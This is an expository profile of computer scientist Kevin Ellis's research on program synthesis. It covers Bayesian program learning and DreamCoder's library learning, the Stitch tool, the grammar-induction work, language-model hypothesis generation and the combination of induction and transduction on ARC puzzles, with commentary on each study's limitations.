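# Kevin Ellis: his career in program synthesis, from MIT to Cornell

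## Learning as program writing: Ellis's first work at MIT, to 2018

Kevin Ellis is a computer scientist at Cornell University who builds artificial intelligence systems that learn by writing computer programs, and uses them as models of how people learn. He received a bachelor's degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2014 and a doctorate there in 2020. The doctorate was in cognitive science, according to the library record of his thesis, *Algorithms for learning to induce programs* (2020). He then worked as a research scientist at the company Common Sense Machines and as an assistant professor at Cornell, according to a note on him from the podcast The Thesis Review.

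### Programs as explanations

Program synthesis means automatically constructing a computer program that meets a specification. In program induction, the branch Ellis works in, the specification is a set of examples or observations that the program has to explain. For example, if someone types "01" beside the date 1/21/2001 in a spreadsheet, the software has to find a rule to apply to the rest of the column.

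There are too many possible Python programs to search through, so researchers usually pick a domain-specific language, a small programming language whose building blocks suit one kind of problem. A language for text editing might contain little more than commands for cutting out part of a string, inserting fixed text and joining the pieces.

Even a small language holds many programs that fit the same few examples, and the learner needs some way to rank them. Tenenbaum and Ellis (2016), in *Bayesian program learning*, a set of lecture slides, gave this rule:

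P(program | data) ∝ P(data | program) × P(program)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right, the likelihood, measures how well the program accounts for the data. The second, the prior, measures how plausible the program was before any data were seen. In the version Ellis used in 2016, the prior halves with every extra bit of program length, so P(program) ∝ 2^(−length).

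Suppose the data are two examples, 1→2 and 3→6. "Double the input" explains both and might take 8 bits to write down. A lookup table ("for 1 answer 2, for 3 answer 6") explains them equally well but might take 20. Their likelihoods are the same, so only their priors differ, and doubling is 2^(−8) / 2^(−20) = 2^12 = 4,096 times more probable. The difference matters for a new input such as 5, which the table doesn't cover. "Add one" may be as short as doubling, but it turns 3 into 4, so its likelihood is zero and it is ruled out.

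This rule is hard to turn into a working system for two reasons. First, someone has to choose the prior, which in practice means choosing the language, because a program's length depends on the building blocks available. In a language without arithmetic, the lookup table might well be the shorter program. Second, the system has to search an infinite space of programs, where the number of candidates grows exponentially with length.

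### Two advisers and a solver

Ellis's method combined ideas from his two doctoral advisers, Joshua Tenenbaum and Armando Solar-Lezama. Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist, builds probabilistic models of human learning. In 2015, he, Brenden Lake and Ruslan Salakhutdinov published a model that learns new handwritten characters from very few examples by inferring programs for drawing them. Solar-Lezama came from programming languages research, and his 2008 doctoral thesis at Berkeley introduced Sketch, a program synthesizer.

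With Sketch, a person writes an outline of a program and leaves parts open. The tool turns the open choices into true-or-false variables, adds constraints that force the finished program to meet the specification, and passes everything to a SAT solver, a general-purpose engine for finding values that satisfy logical constraints. *Sampling for Bayesian Program Learning* (2016), by Ellis, Solar-Lezama and Tenenbaum, gives a toy example. Its language has only an input i and the operation nand, which outputs 0 when both of its inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. The program must output 1 when i is 0. The solver sets three variables, which encode the 3-bit program nand(i, i).

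Earlier work on learning programs had mostly assumed clean pairs of inputs and outputs. Ellis, Solar-Lezama and Tenenbaum, in *Unsupervised Learning by Program Synthesis* (2015), dropped that assumption. Their method treats the data as the output of an unknown program running on unknown inputs, with some noise on top, and looks for the program and inputs that together minimize a total description length:

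program length + sum over observations of (input length + reconstruction error)

This is the Bayesian rule again, because taking negative logarithms turns a product of probabilities into a sum of lengths. Solvers of this kind check whether constraints hold but don't search for the best solution. So the method uses the solver to find any solution, then repeatedly searches for a shorter one until the solver can't find one.

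The first test used 23 visual puzzles that François Fleuret and colleagues had designed to be natural for people and hard for machines. Each puzzle has two classes of images, and the learner must work out what sets them apart. For instance, two shapes might always touch in one class. A parser first converted each image into a list of shapes, with their positions and sizes and which ones touched or contained others. The solver then looked for a short program that steers a drawing "turtle" and reproduces the examples. To classify a new image, the system measured how many extra bits it would take to encode the image with each class, and chose the class that needed fewer.

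Tenenbaum and Ellis reported that the system solved 17 of the 23 puzzles with six examples per puzzle, three from each class. People solved 19.85 on average after about 6.27 examples. The best earlier machine-learning method solved 11 with 10,000 examples. Part of the system's success might have come from the parser, which processed the images, so Ellis and colleagues gave a conventional classifier features from the same parses. It also solved 11. This was a fairly weak control because the classifier received only four counts per image, such as the number of shapes and how many were touching, and no positions. The system's language could not express the rotation of a shape, which some of the puzzles require.

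The second test used five inflected forms of each of the 5,000 most frequent English verbs, in phonetic spelling, and the program had to generate all five from a stem. The model treated irregular verbs such as "run" as noise, with a 10 percent chance that any given form ignored the rules. The solver could not handle thousands of verbs at once, so the researchers drew many random subsets of four to seven verbs, synthesized a program for each subset, and kept the one that best fitted the training half of the data. Its rules are close to those in a grammar book. For the past tense, it adds a separate syllable after t or d (as in "wanted"), a "d" sound after other voiced sounds, and a "t" sound after the rest.

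The learner's error rate in splitting verbs into stem and ending was 3.16 percent, against 16.43 percent for Morfessor, an established system. Ellis and colleagues called this only a sanity check, since the learner was told in advance that English verbs take suffixes and which forms shared a stem. Given the invented verb "glee", it predicted "gleed" but could not offer "gled" as a plausible alternative, because its language could not express such a pattern. An earlier model by Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes does capture this.

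### When the shortest program is the wrong one

A learner that keeps only the most probable program can be badly wrong when it has seen only one or two examples. In one case from the 2016 slides, the system was shown that (7 4 3) becomes (3 4 7). Its shortest program reversed the list, but the person meant to sort it. Two more examples corrected this. When the system was shown only that (3 2 4 1) becomes (1 2 3 4), it chose a program that counts up to the length of the list, and this time it gave nearly all the probability to the wrong answer.

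*Sampling for Bayesian Program Learning* was an attempt to preserve uncertainty about which program is correct. Its system, ProgramSample, draws programs at random in proportion to their probability, so an ambiguous example yields several different candidates. For the date that becomes "01", it produced programs that take everything from the last 0 onward, take the last two characters, or always print "01".

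Drawing such samples from a SAT solver is difficult because a solver returns solutions in no particular order. Earlier researchers had dealt with this by adding random parity constraints, each requiring that an odd (or even) number of variables in some random set be true. Each constraint eliminates about half of the solutions without favoring any, so after enough of them, the few that remain are nearly a uniform random sample. To make short programs more likely, one can include multiple copies of each program, doubling the number of copies for each bit shorter the program is.

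The number of copies is a problem because existing methods could handle cases where the likeliest solution was perhaps 20 times as probable as the least likely, but for programs the ratio often exceeds 2^50. Ellis and colleagues capped the ratio with an algorithm that treats every program longer than some threshold as if it were exactly that long. The algorithm then discards most of the long programs that this lets in, at the rate needed to restore the right odds. They proved that the result can be made as close to the true distribution as desired with more computation. Without the cap, the algorithm produced no samples for the text-editing problems in an hour.

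They tested it on 19 text-editing problems and three list problems (sorting, reversing and counting). A text-editing sample took between 21 and 84 seconds on average. With the largest training set, 5 to 11 examples, the system recovered a correct recursive sorting routine from lists of at most three elements, which the researchers tested on lists of up to 14. But a single sorting sample then took about 26 minutes. On text editing, the sampler's top guess was about as good as the single shortest program. The sampler did better when a user could choose from several suggestions, as with a spelling checker. The method also required that relatively few programs fit the examples. The largest sets of such programs in the experiments had about ten million members.

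Length may also be the wrong measure. Sumit Gulwani of Microsoft had created Flash Fill, the Excel feature that learns text edits from examples. In *Learning to Learn Programs from Examples*, Ellis and Gulwani (2017) proposed judging a program by what it does when it runs. They were motivated by a failure in PROSE, the Microsoft library that grew out of Flash Fill. Given an example in which "Rebecca" becomes "Dr. Rebecca", PROSE turned "Oliver" into "Do. Oliver". It had been tuned to avoid fixed text and favor copying the first letter of the input, so it took the "r" of "Dr." from "Rebecca". A prior learned from data made the same mistake when it was based only on the program's text.

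The record of the program's execution reveals the error, because the faulty program reads overlapping pieces of the input, which intended programs seldom do. The outputs can also reveal an error, since a column with one entry unlike all the others probably came from the wrong program. Ellis and Gulwani trained a model on such features and used it to choose among up to 1,000 programs that PROSE had proposed. On 447 text-transformation problems, the model was right 83.5 percent of the time when tested outside its training data. PROSE was right 76.4 percent of the time, even though its engineers had tuned it by hand on those same problems. On 488 problems of extracting tables from text, the gain was smaller, 69.2 against 65.8 percent. *Learning to Learn Programs from Examples* also reports 57.9 percent accuracy on the text-transformation problems using features of the program text alone, and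 66.5 percent using features of the outputs alone. Listing 1,000 candidates took nearly three seconds, compared with half a second for one, which is a significant delay in a spreadsheet.

Ellis and Gulwani are also co-inventors on two Microsoft patents from 2020, according to Patent Leaderboard's page on Kevin Michael Ellis. The title of one, "Behavior feature use in programming by example", closely matches the paper. The other, on sampling from datasets, also appears alongside Ellis's academic papers in his publication list at GrantForward, a database of researchers and grants.

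### Learning where to search

The 2015 work on visual puzzles had depended on a hand-built parser and clean images. In *Learning to Infer Graphics Programs from Hand-Drawn Images* (2017; conference version 2018), Ellis, Ritchie and colleagues replaced the parser with a neural network and worked with hand-drawn sketches of the kind of diagram common in machine-learning papers.

The system works in two stages. First, a neural network takes in the drawing and what has been reproduced so far, and proposes the next command, which draws a circle, rectangle or line at coordinates on a 16-by-16 grid. A single wrong command could spoil everything after it, so the system works on many partial drawings at once and favors those that resemble the target. This produces a flat list of commands that doesn't express the pattern behind them. Sketch then searches for the shortest program that produces the same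 list, in a language with loops, conditions and reflections. In one case, it reduced a list of 16 rectangles to three lines of code, with one loop inside another.

The network trained on 100,000 artificial scenes, with noise that imitated an unsteady hand. On 100 real drawings, made with some care on graph paper, its first guess was exactly right for 63 percent. Preferring interpretations that had simple programs raised this to 67 percent, while always picking the best of the network's top candidates would have given 70 percent. A program, unlike a list of commands, also makes it possible to continue a diagram's pattern by raising the number of times a loop runs.

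Search was the bottleneck. Sketch is guaranteed to find the shortest program within the limits a person sets, but not within any particular time, and on 27 percent of the drawings it had found nothing after an hour. Ellis and colleagues therefore divided the search into 24 smaller ones, according to whether the program could use loops, whether it could use reflections, how deeply its commands could nest, and whether the solver tackled the drawing piece by piece. A small learned model used the numbers of circles, rectangles and lines in the drawing to divide the computing time among the 24 searches. If a search needs 10 seconds and gets half of the time, it finishes after 20. Training minimized this finishing time, the time a search needs divided by its share, so the model had to balance a search's speed against its chance of containing the answer. The median time fell from 274 seconds to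 28, and the failure rate after an hour fell to 2 percent. A neural network that generated programs directly from images failed on 94 percent of the drawings.

This work applied learning to the second obstacle, the search. People still largely handled the first. They had written the languages for turtles, verbs, lists and diagrams, and each system could find only programs that its language could express. In 2015 Ellis and colleagues had already argued that AI systems should learn a good prior over time, as humans do.

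Another of Tenenbaum's students, Eyal Dechter, had set a precedent in 2013, when he and colleagues published an algorithm called EC. It solves the easy problems in a collection, looks for pieces of code that recur in the solutions, and stores them as new building blocks that help it solve harder problems. Starting with only the NAND operation, it built complicated logical circuits. Ellis was close to this work. He and Dechter co-wrote a 2014 paper with others on learning text edits from single examples, which later supplied the test problems for the 2016 experiments, and Dechter's thesis thanks Ellis as a collaborator. The technical part of the 2016 slides ends with EC, under a heading about the future, and the system that Ellis, Wong and colleagues later described in *DreamCoder* uses EC's central idea.

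## The doctoral thesis and DreamCoder: systems that learn their own concepts

Ellis defended his doctoral thesis over Zoom on June 12, 2020, according to an event page from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences. He argued in the thesis that source code is a promising way to represent an AI system's knowledge. Programs can express a very wide range of ideas, people can read them, people and machines can reuse their parts, and a learner may need only a few examples to find the right one. He named two obstacles that had also shaped his earlier work, the choice of a prior and the size of the search, and proposed that a system could learn to overcome both. His case studies came from vision, linguistics and "learning to learn". Three days after the defense, Ellis and colleagues posted the first paper on DreamCoder, which learns a prior and a search strategy together.

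### The forerunner, EC2

Dechter's EC algorithm stored recurring code but had no neural network to guide its search. Ellis and colleagues added one in *Library Learning for Neurally-Guided Bayesian Program Induction* (2018). Their system, EC2, repeatedly searches for programs that solve a set of tasks, adds recurring code to a library, and trains a recognition model. This model is a neural network that predicts from a task which building blocks its solution will use.

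EC2 can also store code with gaps in it, while EC could store only complete pieces. If one program changes periods to hyphens and another changes hyphens to commas, EC2 extracts a routine for changing any character to any other.

Ellis and colleagues tested what each half contributed by removing it. The table gives the share of new problems solved.

| Problems | Full EC2 | Without the recognition model | Without library learning |
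|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of numbers | 94% | 79% | 35% |
| Text editing | 74% | 43% | 33% |
| Fitting formulas to curves | 84% | 75% | 38% |

Removing the library hurt performance more in every domain. But EC2 could only find shared code that was already visible in its solutions, and two programs can have the same structure even when their code looks quite different. DreamCoder's main technical advance was overcoming this limitation.

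### How DreamCoder works

DreamCoder takes its name from the wake-sleep algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton, Peter Dayan and colleagues published in 1995. That algorithm alternates between explaining real data and training a network on data it has generated. DreamCoder starts with a basic programming language and typically 100 to 200 tasks, with no solutions given, and cycles through three phases.

In the waking phase, the system takes a random batch of tasks. For each task, the recognition model estimates how likely each building block is to appear in a given position, such as the second input to a division. The system then generates and runs programs, from most to least probable, until time runs out. It keeps up to five solutions per task, ranked by the Bayesian rule. The recognition model runs only once per task, so it doesn't slow down the search.

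During **abstraction sleep**, DreamCoder rewrites its solutions to expose shared code. In an example from Ellis and colleagues, one task is to double every number in a list and another is to subtract one from every number. Each solution is a recursive function that walks through the list, with the arithmetic written inside it. If the arithmetic is instead passed in as an input, the two functions become identical. The shared function is "map", a standard programming function that applies any operation to every element of a list.

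These rewrites reverse an ordinary step in running a program, in which the computer substitutes an input into the body of a function. DreamCoder reverses up to three of these steps. Even with that limit, the example has about 10^14 possible rewrites, which would take centuries to list, so DreamCoder builds a graph in which different rewrites share their common parts. The graph has about a million nodes and takes minutes to compute.

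The system then has to decide what to keep. In the 2020 version, Ellis and colleagues gave this objective for a library L:

maximize P(L) × ∏ₓ max over ρ of [ P(x | ρ) × P(ρ | L) ]

Here x ranges over the solved tasks, ∏ₓ means multiplying across them, and ρ ranges over the rewrites of the solution to x. P(L) is higher for smaller libraries. The other two factors are the likelihood and prior of the Bayesian rule. The likelihood is 1 or 0 for a task made of inputs and outputs. The prior now depends on the program's length in the new language. In terms of length, the best library minimizes its own length plus the total length of all the solutions rewritten with it.

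If a ten-symbol piece of code appears in six solutions, replacing each copy with a one-symbol name reduces 60 symbols to six. Storing the code once takes ten symbols, so the net saving is 44. If the code appeared in only one solution, storing it would take more symbols than it saved. The system keeps adding routines until the score stops improving. The 2021 conference version scores all the stored solutions for each task and adds a penalty for the number of probabilities the library requires.

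During dream sleep, the system trains its recognition model, half on tasks it solved while awake and half on tasks it invents. To invent a task, it assembles a random program from the library and runs it on inputs taken from the real tasks. A few hundred real tasks would be far too few to train a large network, but the system can invent an unlimited number. The invented tasks also improve as the library grows. In the drawing domain, the early ones were mostly simple line segments, but after 20 cycles they combined learned shapes into elaborate patterns.

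The original wake-sleep algorithm would train the network to predict the random program that produced each task. DreamCoder instead looks for the most probable program that solves the task and trains the network to predict it. The network therefore learns to favor one way of writing each solution and to avoid pointless variants. In a small test on sums, 37.4 percent of the programs sampled with EC2's method added zero, compared with 2.5 percent with DreamCoder's.

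### Sorting a list

The paper's main example is learning to sort numbers, one of 109 training tasks about lists. DreamCoder first learned "filter", which keeps the elements of a list that pass some test. It used filter to build a routine for finding the largest element, then used that routine to build one for finding the nth largest. After six cycles, it could sort a list by finding the nth largest number for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The sorting program has five function calls, and DreamCoder found it in less than ten minutes.

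The same program has 32 calls when written out in the starting language. Ellis and colleagues estimated that finding it by brute force would take more than 10^72 years.

They credited Sam Tenka with an observation that explains the difference. The difficulty of a search grows roughly as breadth^depth, where breadth is the number of plausible choices at each step and depth is the size of the program. Library learning makes programs shorter but adds choices at each step, and the recognition model then narrows those choices. For example, with made-up breadths, 20 choices at each of 32 steps give about 4 × 10^41 candidates. A library that doubles the choices to 40 but needs only five steps reduces that to about 100 million. If the recognition model narrows the choices to ten, 100,000 are left.

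### Results across eight domains

Ellis and colleagues tested DreamCoder on lists, text editing, drawing, block towers, text patterns, curve fitting, physics formulas and basic recursive programming. On 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 program synthesis competition, it solved 3.7 percent before learning and 79.6 percent after, with ten minutes per problem. The competition's best entry, CVC4, had solved 82.4 percent with an hour and eight processors per problem. Given the same time and processors, DreamCoder solved 84.3 percent. It also used one learned library for all the problems, whereas the competition supplied a different handmade one for each.

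The drawing and tower tasks show most clearly that the two kinds of learning depend on each other. The full system learned to solve nearly all of the new problems, but it never solved more than 60 percent when either library learning or the recognition model was removed. Across domains, deeper libraries were associated with more solved tasks (a correlation of 0.79). This is weaker evidence because each data point is one cycle of one run, and both quantities tend to rise during training.

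For physics, the system received numerical examples of 60 laws and identities from exam "cheat sheets", and started with arithmetic and general list operations. It built up vector sums and inner products, then a template for inverse-square laws that covered both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force. The 2020 paper reported that it learned 93 percent of the laws. In the 2021 version, Ellis and colleagues explained that this was the best of five runs, which averaged 84.3 percent, and that they reported it because their aim was to find the best library. EC2 averaged 81.1 percent, so the gain over it here was small. "Rediscovering" physics is also a generous description, because the data came from the laws themselves and the system didn't have to work out what to measure.

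The new rewriting method made a bigger difference in the recursive programming experiment. DreamCoder began with a small subset of the 1959 version of the language Lisp, plus a general means of recursion, and solved all 20 introductory programming tasks it was given. It first reinvented "fold", which collapses a list into a single result, then "unfold", which builds a list up, and defined its other recursive routines in terms of these two. EC2 produced a larger library of less general routines and failed on the harder tasks. This experiment did not use the recognition model, because Ellis and colleagues thought it would be of little use with so few problems.

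### What people still had to supply

DreamCoder reduces hand-design but still requires a good deal of it. For the list tasks, the starting language included ready-made tests for prime numbers and perfect squares. People also chose the form of the neural network to suit each domain. The tasks need to range from easy to hard, and the same concepts have to be useful throughout, because easy problems about lists would not prepare the system for hard problems about graphs.

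In the EC2 paper, Ellis and colleagues had asked whether assembling such a collection of tasks is easier than designing a language by hand. They expected some hand-design to continue in the near term, especially in well-understood areas such as text editing. But they argued that in the long run an AI system must learn about a new domain from experience, so it is reasonable for it to need tasks to learn from. That is a fair answer for AI research, but it doesn't much help someone with only a few problems in a new domain.

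DreamCoder was also limited by the amount of computation it needed. Training usually took about a day on 20 to 100 processors, and the recursive programming experiment took five days on 64, or nearly a year of processor time. Ellis and colleagues gave this as a reason not to learn everything from scratch. They preferred to build in general-purpose ingredients and learn specialized ones, an approach inspired by Solar-Lezama's work on sketching. They also acknowledged that much real-world data is messier than their tasks, and that a full programming language includes data types and design patterns that DreamCoder does not learn. *Bayesian Program Learning by Decompiling Amortized Knowledge* (2023) points out that although DreamCoder learns its library and search strategy together, it does not explicitly take into account how they affect each other.

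Ellis and colleagues published a journal version of the DreamCoder paper in 2023, in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A*. Its second author, Lionel Wong, also worked on a much faster method of library learning.

### Stitch: faster library learning

That method came from a team led by Matthew Bowers and Theo Olausson at MIT, which included Ellis, by then at Cornell, and both of his former advisers. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (2022) introduced their tool, Stitch. While DreamCoder generates a huge number of rewrites and then looks for something they share, Stitch leaves the programs as they are and builds the shared routine directly by filling in an almost blank template.

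In the Stitch paper's example, the template "3 + ?" matches four places in three short arithmetic programs. The more specific template "3 + (? × ?)" matches only three of those places. Filling in a template can never make it match more places, and the saving at each place can't exceed the size of the code there. The total size of the matching code is therefore an upper limit on what any completion of the template could save. If that limit is below the saving from the best routine found so far, Stitch drops the template and everything that could grow from it.

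Bowers and colleagues ran Stitch on programs recorded during DreamCoder's experiments in five domains. Stitch was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder and used less than a hundredth of the memory, even though it had one processor and DreamCoder had eight. Its libraries usually shortened programs as well as DreamCoder's or better. The comparison left out the search for solutions and the training of the network, so the speed-up applies only to library learning.

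They also tried larger collections, each with 250 drawing or tower-building programs, which Wong and colleagues had assembled for a study comparing people with machines. DreamCoder found no routines in any of them, despite hours of running time and 256 gigabytes of memory. Stitch took about a minute or less on average, and shrank programs it hadn't seen by a factor of 2.55 to 11.57, depending on the collection.

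Stitch, however, finds only patterns that are visible in the code. By itself it can't learn "map" from the doubling and subtracting programs, and on list problems DreamCoder's libraries were sometimes better. Bowers and colleagues showed that running one round of DreamCoder-style rewriting before Stitch recovers "map". In their tests, this combination learned many of the routines that Stitch missed by itself, using less than 2 percent of DreamCoder's computing time.

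### Grammars as programs

The linguistics work is about how languages build words from parts and how the sounds change when those parts are joined. Ellis first studied this in an MIT class taught by Adam Albright and Timothy O'Donnell, according to the MIT News article *AI that can learn the patterns of human language* (Zewe, 2022). O'Donnell became a co-author, as did Albright, whose earlier model of English verbs had handled "gled".

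In *Synthesizing theories of human language with Bayesian program induction*, Ellis, Albright and colleagues (2022) gave their system 70 textbook problems from 58 languages. Each problem gives at most a few hundred words with their meanings, and the system must find the stems, prefixes, suffixes and sound rules that together produce every form.

In Serbo-Croatian, for example, feminine adjectives add "a" to the masculine form. The word for "clear" seems to break this rule, because it is "yasan" in the masculine and "yasna" in the feminine. Both forms come from the stem "yasn", and a separate sound rule inserts an "a" between two consonants at the end of a word. The feminine ends in a vowel, so the sound rule doesn't apply.

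The system looks for the most probable grammar that reproduces all the data, preferring short stems and few, simple rules. It uses Sketch, but Sketch can't find a large grammar all at once. So the system starts with no rules, finds words that its current grammar gets wrong, and has Sketch look for the smallest change to the grammar that explains them along with everything covered so far. Each search is far smaller, but the system is no longer guaranteed to find the best grammar, because it can get stuck where no small change helps.

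Zewe reported that the system found a correct set of rules for 60 percent of the problems. In the paper, however, 60 percent is the share of problems for which the system recovered the whole lexicon (the stems, prefixes and suffixes). It recovered most of the lexicon for 79 percent. The researchers checked the rules by hand, in consultation with Albright, for only 15 randomly chosen problems. In that sample, when the lexicon was entirely right, the system had nearly always found all the rules and seldom added false ones. So 60 percent is a reasonable estimate for the rules too, but it rests on a small sample that the researchers graded themselves.

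An earlier program, SyPhon, failed on 76 percent of the data set, but it took minutes, while the new system took 3.6 hours on average. Much of the new system's success depends on knowledge that people built into it. It did worse when Ellis and colleagues replaced its description of how the mouth produces sounds with a simpler one from the first half of a textbook. The system can't handle languages that form words by copying syllables, as Tagalog does.

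Some of the remaining knowledge can be learned by solving problems from many languages together. Using a method from O'Donnell's earlier research, which EC2 had also adapted, the system searched its own solutions to 30 of the problems for recurring pieces of rules. It found 21 templates without access to any correct answers. One describes vowel harmony, in which the vowels of a word have to match in some respect. In Turkish, for example, the plural ending is "-ler" or "-lar" depending on the stem. The templates make common kinds of rules more probable without ruling out others. When the system retried the hardest problems with them, it solved an average of 31 percent more of each.

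Ellis and colleagues also tested the system on made-up words from experiments with infants. After training on words such as "wofewo" and "mikami", where the first and last syllables match, it gave higher probability to new words with that pattern than to words such as "wofefe". Learning the pattern from only a few examples required a representation of syllables that the textbook problems had not used.

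For small problems like these, the system can list every grammar that makes the best trade-off between simplicity and fit to the data. In one Polish problem, the textbook's author had accidentally chosen only stems with the vowels "o" or "u", and one of the grammars the system listed treated this as a rule of Polish.

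## From Common Sense Machines to Cornell, and the ARC puzzles, 2020 to 2024

Ellis was looking for a faculty job in early 2020, a few months before he defended his thesis. On February 11, he gave a talk at Princeton titled *Building Machines that Discover Generalizable, Interpretable Knowledge*, hosted by Tom Griffiths, a cognitive scientist known for Bayesian models of learning. Ellis called a human-like machine learner "a very distant, long-term goal for the field" and argued that program induction would play a role in building one. In the near term, he saw practical uses for program induction in language learning, scene understanding and programming by example.

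By December he was a research scientist at Common Sense Machines and was due to start as an assistant professor at Cornell in summer 2021. This comes from his biography for *Growing generalizable, interpretable knowledge with wake-sleep program learning*, a talk on DreamCoder's method at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Tejas Kulkarni and Max Kleiman-Weiner, two other former students of Tenenbaum, had founded Common Sense Machines, which later specialized in software that generates 3D models from text and images. Neither the biography nor the note from The Thesis Review mentions any projects Ellis worked on there.

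In 2021 Ellis also co-wrote *Neurosymbolic Programming*, a survey of methods for learning programs that combine neural networks with ordinary code. His co-authors were Swarat Chaudhuri, Oleksandr Polozov, Rishabh Singh, Solar-Lezama and Yisong Yue.

At Cornell, he and his student Hao Tang worked on a hard case of this problem, in which a neural network turns an image into symbols, a program computes with the symbols, and the system has to learn both at once. In their slides *Non-Canonical Tasks in Synthesis and Learning*, Ellis, Key and colleagues (2023) explained why gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, fails here without extra help. One reason is that the network can learn to do the whole computation, leaving a program that just passes its input along. Training on several tasks at once helps, because the same network then has to supply symbols for several programs.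 Allowing more lines of code than the task needs makes a working program easier to find, but the program tends to be bloated, so Tang and Ellis added a penalty for length.

### Language models as a source of hypotheses

Large language models changed how Ellis dealt with the two old problems of choosing a language and searching it. DreamCoder had to learn each domain from scratch, but a language model already trained on huge amounts of text and code can suggest plausible hypotheses in English or Python, languages far too large for DreamCoder to search.

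However, nobody can prove the suggestions correct. A traditional synthesizer checks its program against a formal specification, but a request in English is too vague for that. Ellis and colleagues described a tool, Speculyzer, that estimates whether a generated program is correct. The language model writes many candidate programs and tests. A program looks more trustworthy if it passes many of the tests and if many other programs pass the same ones. It looks less trustworthy if the candidates behave in many different ways. A simple classifier turns these signals into a probability, and the tool can decline to answer when the probability is low. At one setting, it answered 42 percent of the problems and made no mistakes, but according to the slides, no neural system for turning English into code will be free of errors.

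Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, used language models to study how people learn a concept from a few examples. His model has a language model propose hypotheses in ordinary English, then weighs them by the Bayesian rule. To compute the likelihood, it translates each hypothesis into Python and runs the code. The prediction for a new item adds up the evidence:

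P(new item belongs | examples) ≈ total weight of the hypotheses that include it

The weights add up to 1, and the model draws only tens to hundreds of hypotheses.

The first test was the Number Game, in which people see a few numbers from a hidden concept and rate how likely other numbers are to belong to it. Between 1 and 100 there are seven powers of two (counting 1) and 50 even numbers, so a random draw is 50/7, or about seven, times as likely to be 16 if the concept is "powers of two" than if it is "even numbers". After 16, 8, 2 and 64, the ratio is (50/7)^4, or about 2,600. These ratios ignore the model's small allowance for noise, and the prior shifts the odds further. People behave similarly. After seeing only 16, they rated 64 about 50 percent likely to belong, but after all four numbers they were almost certain about powers of two.

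Ellis compared the model with the average ratings of eight people from an earlier experiment. He also fitted the prior to human ratings, always leaving out the rating he was about to predict. The fitted model matched people very closely with 50 to 100 hypotheses. The fit became significantly worse when Ellis had the model express its hypotheses in Python instead of English. DreamCoder, which started with a language designed for the Number Game, matched people less closely than the fitted model, even with 10,000 hypotheses. GPT-4 alone gave quite different answers from people, though the game has no correct answers.

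The second test did have correct answers. It used data from 1,596 people learning 112 concepts about colored shapes, such as "the largest blue shape". On each turn, participants saw one to five shapes, picked those they thought belonged, and found out which did. With 100 new hypotheses per turn, Ellis's model explained 81 percent of the variance in people's responses, far more than GPT-4 alone. It was also more accurate than GPT-4 at the task, and within 3 percent of human accuracy.

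The rival formal-language model used 28 logical building blocks that the data set's creator had selected. It fitted the human data slightly less well, even after about a billion search steps. Ellis then invented two concepts, "shapes with the majority color" and "shapes with the least common color", and tested them on 16 new participants. His model correctly predicted that people would learn the majority concept after two turns. It predicted four turns for the least common color, and people needed three. The formal-language model couldn't learn either concept because its building blocks couldn't express them. Ellis had chosen both concepts himself, so the test shows that a fixed language has gaps but not how often they matter.

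Ellis concluded that a language model alone is not effective at inductive reasoning, and that Bayesian weighing is needed to make it more predictable. The evidence for this is mixed. Fitting the prior to human data was critical in the second test, and GPT-4 was not fitted in a comparable way, so some of the advantage came from the human data rather than the Bayesian weighing. The conclusion was also based on the GPT-4 of 2023. Ellis acknowledged that the study leaves open how people come up with hypotheses and whether the approach can handle large systems of rules. He named the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus as one of the outstanding problems that combine reasoning with perception.

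### Two ways to solve an ARC puzzle

François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 as a test of whether a system can deal with unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, where the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right. A solver can use induction, which means finding a rule (here, a program) and running it on the new grid, or transduction, which means predicting the answer without stating a rule.

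By late 2023, researchers had seen that the two approaches solved noticeably different puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the technical report on the 2024 ARC competition. But the systems they were comparing also differed in many other ways. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) made a cleaner comparison in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* by training two models with the same architecture on the same puzzles. Wen-Ding Li of Cornell and Keya Hu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University led the project, and Ellis advised it with Yewen Pu of Autodesk.

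ARC has only a few hundred training puzzles, so the researchers had to make more. They first wrote 100 Python programs by hand, later expanding the set to 160, based on puzzles from the training set. Each program, or "seed", contains a description in English, a function that carries out the puzzle's rule, and another that generates suitable input grids. A language model read several descriptions and wrote new ones that recombined their ideas. It then wrote code for each new description, using similar seeds as a guide. Running the code produced about 400,000 puzzles with known solutions for the final models. This resembles DreamCoder's dream sleep, except that a language model writes the programs instead of the system assembling them at random.

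Both models started from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta. For each puzzle, the induction model learned to write the program and the transduction model learned to write the output grid.

The rule for combining them favors induction, because a computer can check a program. The system samples many programs and discards any that fail to reproduce the examples. If any program survives, the system runs it on the new grid and submits the result. Otherwise, it submits the transduction model's prediction, which it cannot check this way. Nguyen and Trinh (2026) note in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* that, in general, an ARC program can reproduce every example and still be wrong on the test input. In that case, the system may pass over a correct prediction from the transduction model.

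The table gives scores on ARC's 400 public evaluation puzzles, as Li and colleagues reported them.

| Solver | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Induction model | 38.00% |
| Transduction model | 43.00% |
| Both combined | 56.75% |
| Average person | 60.2% |
| Best human result | 97.8% |

The combined system solved about 227 puzzles, while the induction model alone solved about 152. The transduction model therefore solved at least 75 puzzles that the induction model missed, and by the same arithmetic, the induction model solved at least 55 that the transduction model missed. The paper's most important result is that two models with the same architecture and training puzzles differed so much in which puzzles they solved.

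Induction did better on puzzles that need exact computation or several concepts at once, while transduction did better on fuzzier, perceptual ones. This makes sense because a program can count reliably and chain many steps together, but it is hard to write code for a judgment such as which cells look like noise.

The abstract describes the combined result as approaching human-level performance, which is fair for the average person but not for the best. People wrote the seeds while looking at ARC's training puzzles, so the models didn't have to discover the basic concepts themselves. Writing more seeds soon stopped improving the results, but generating more puzzles and sampling more programs continued to help.

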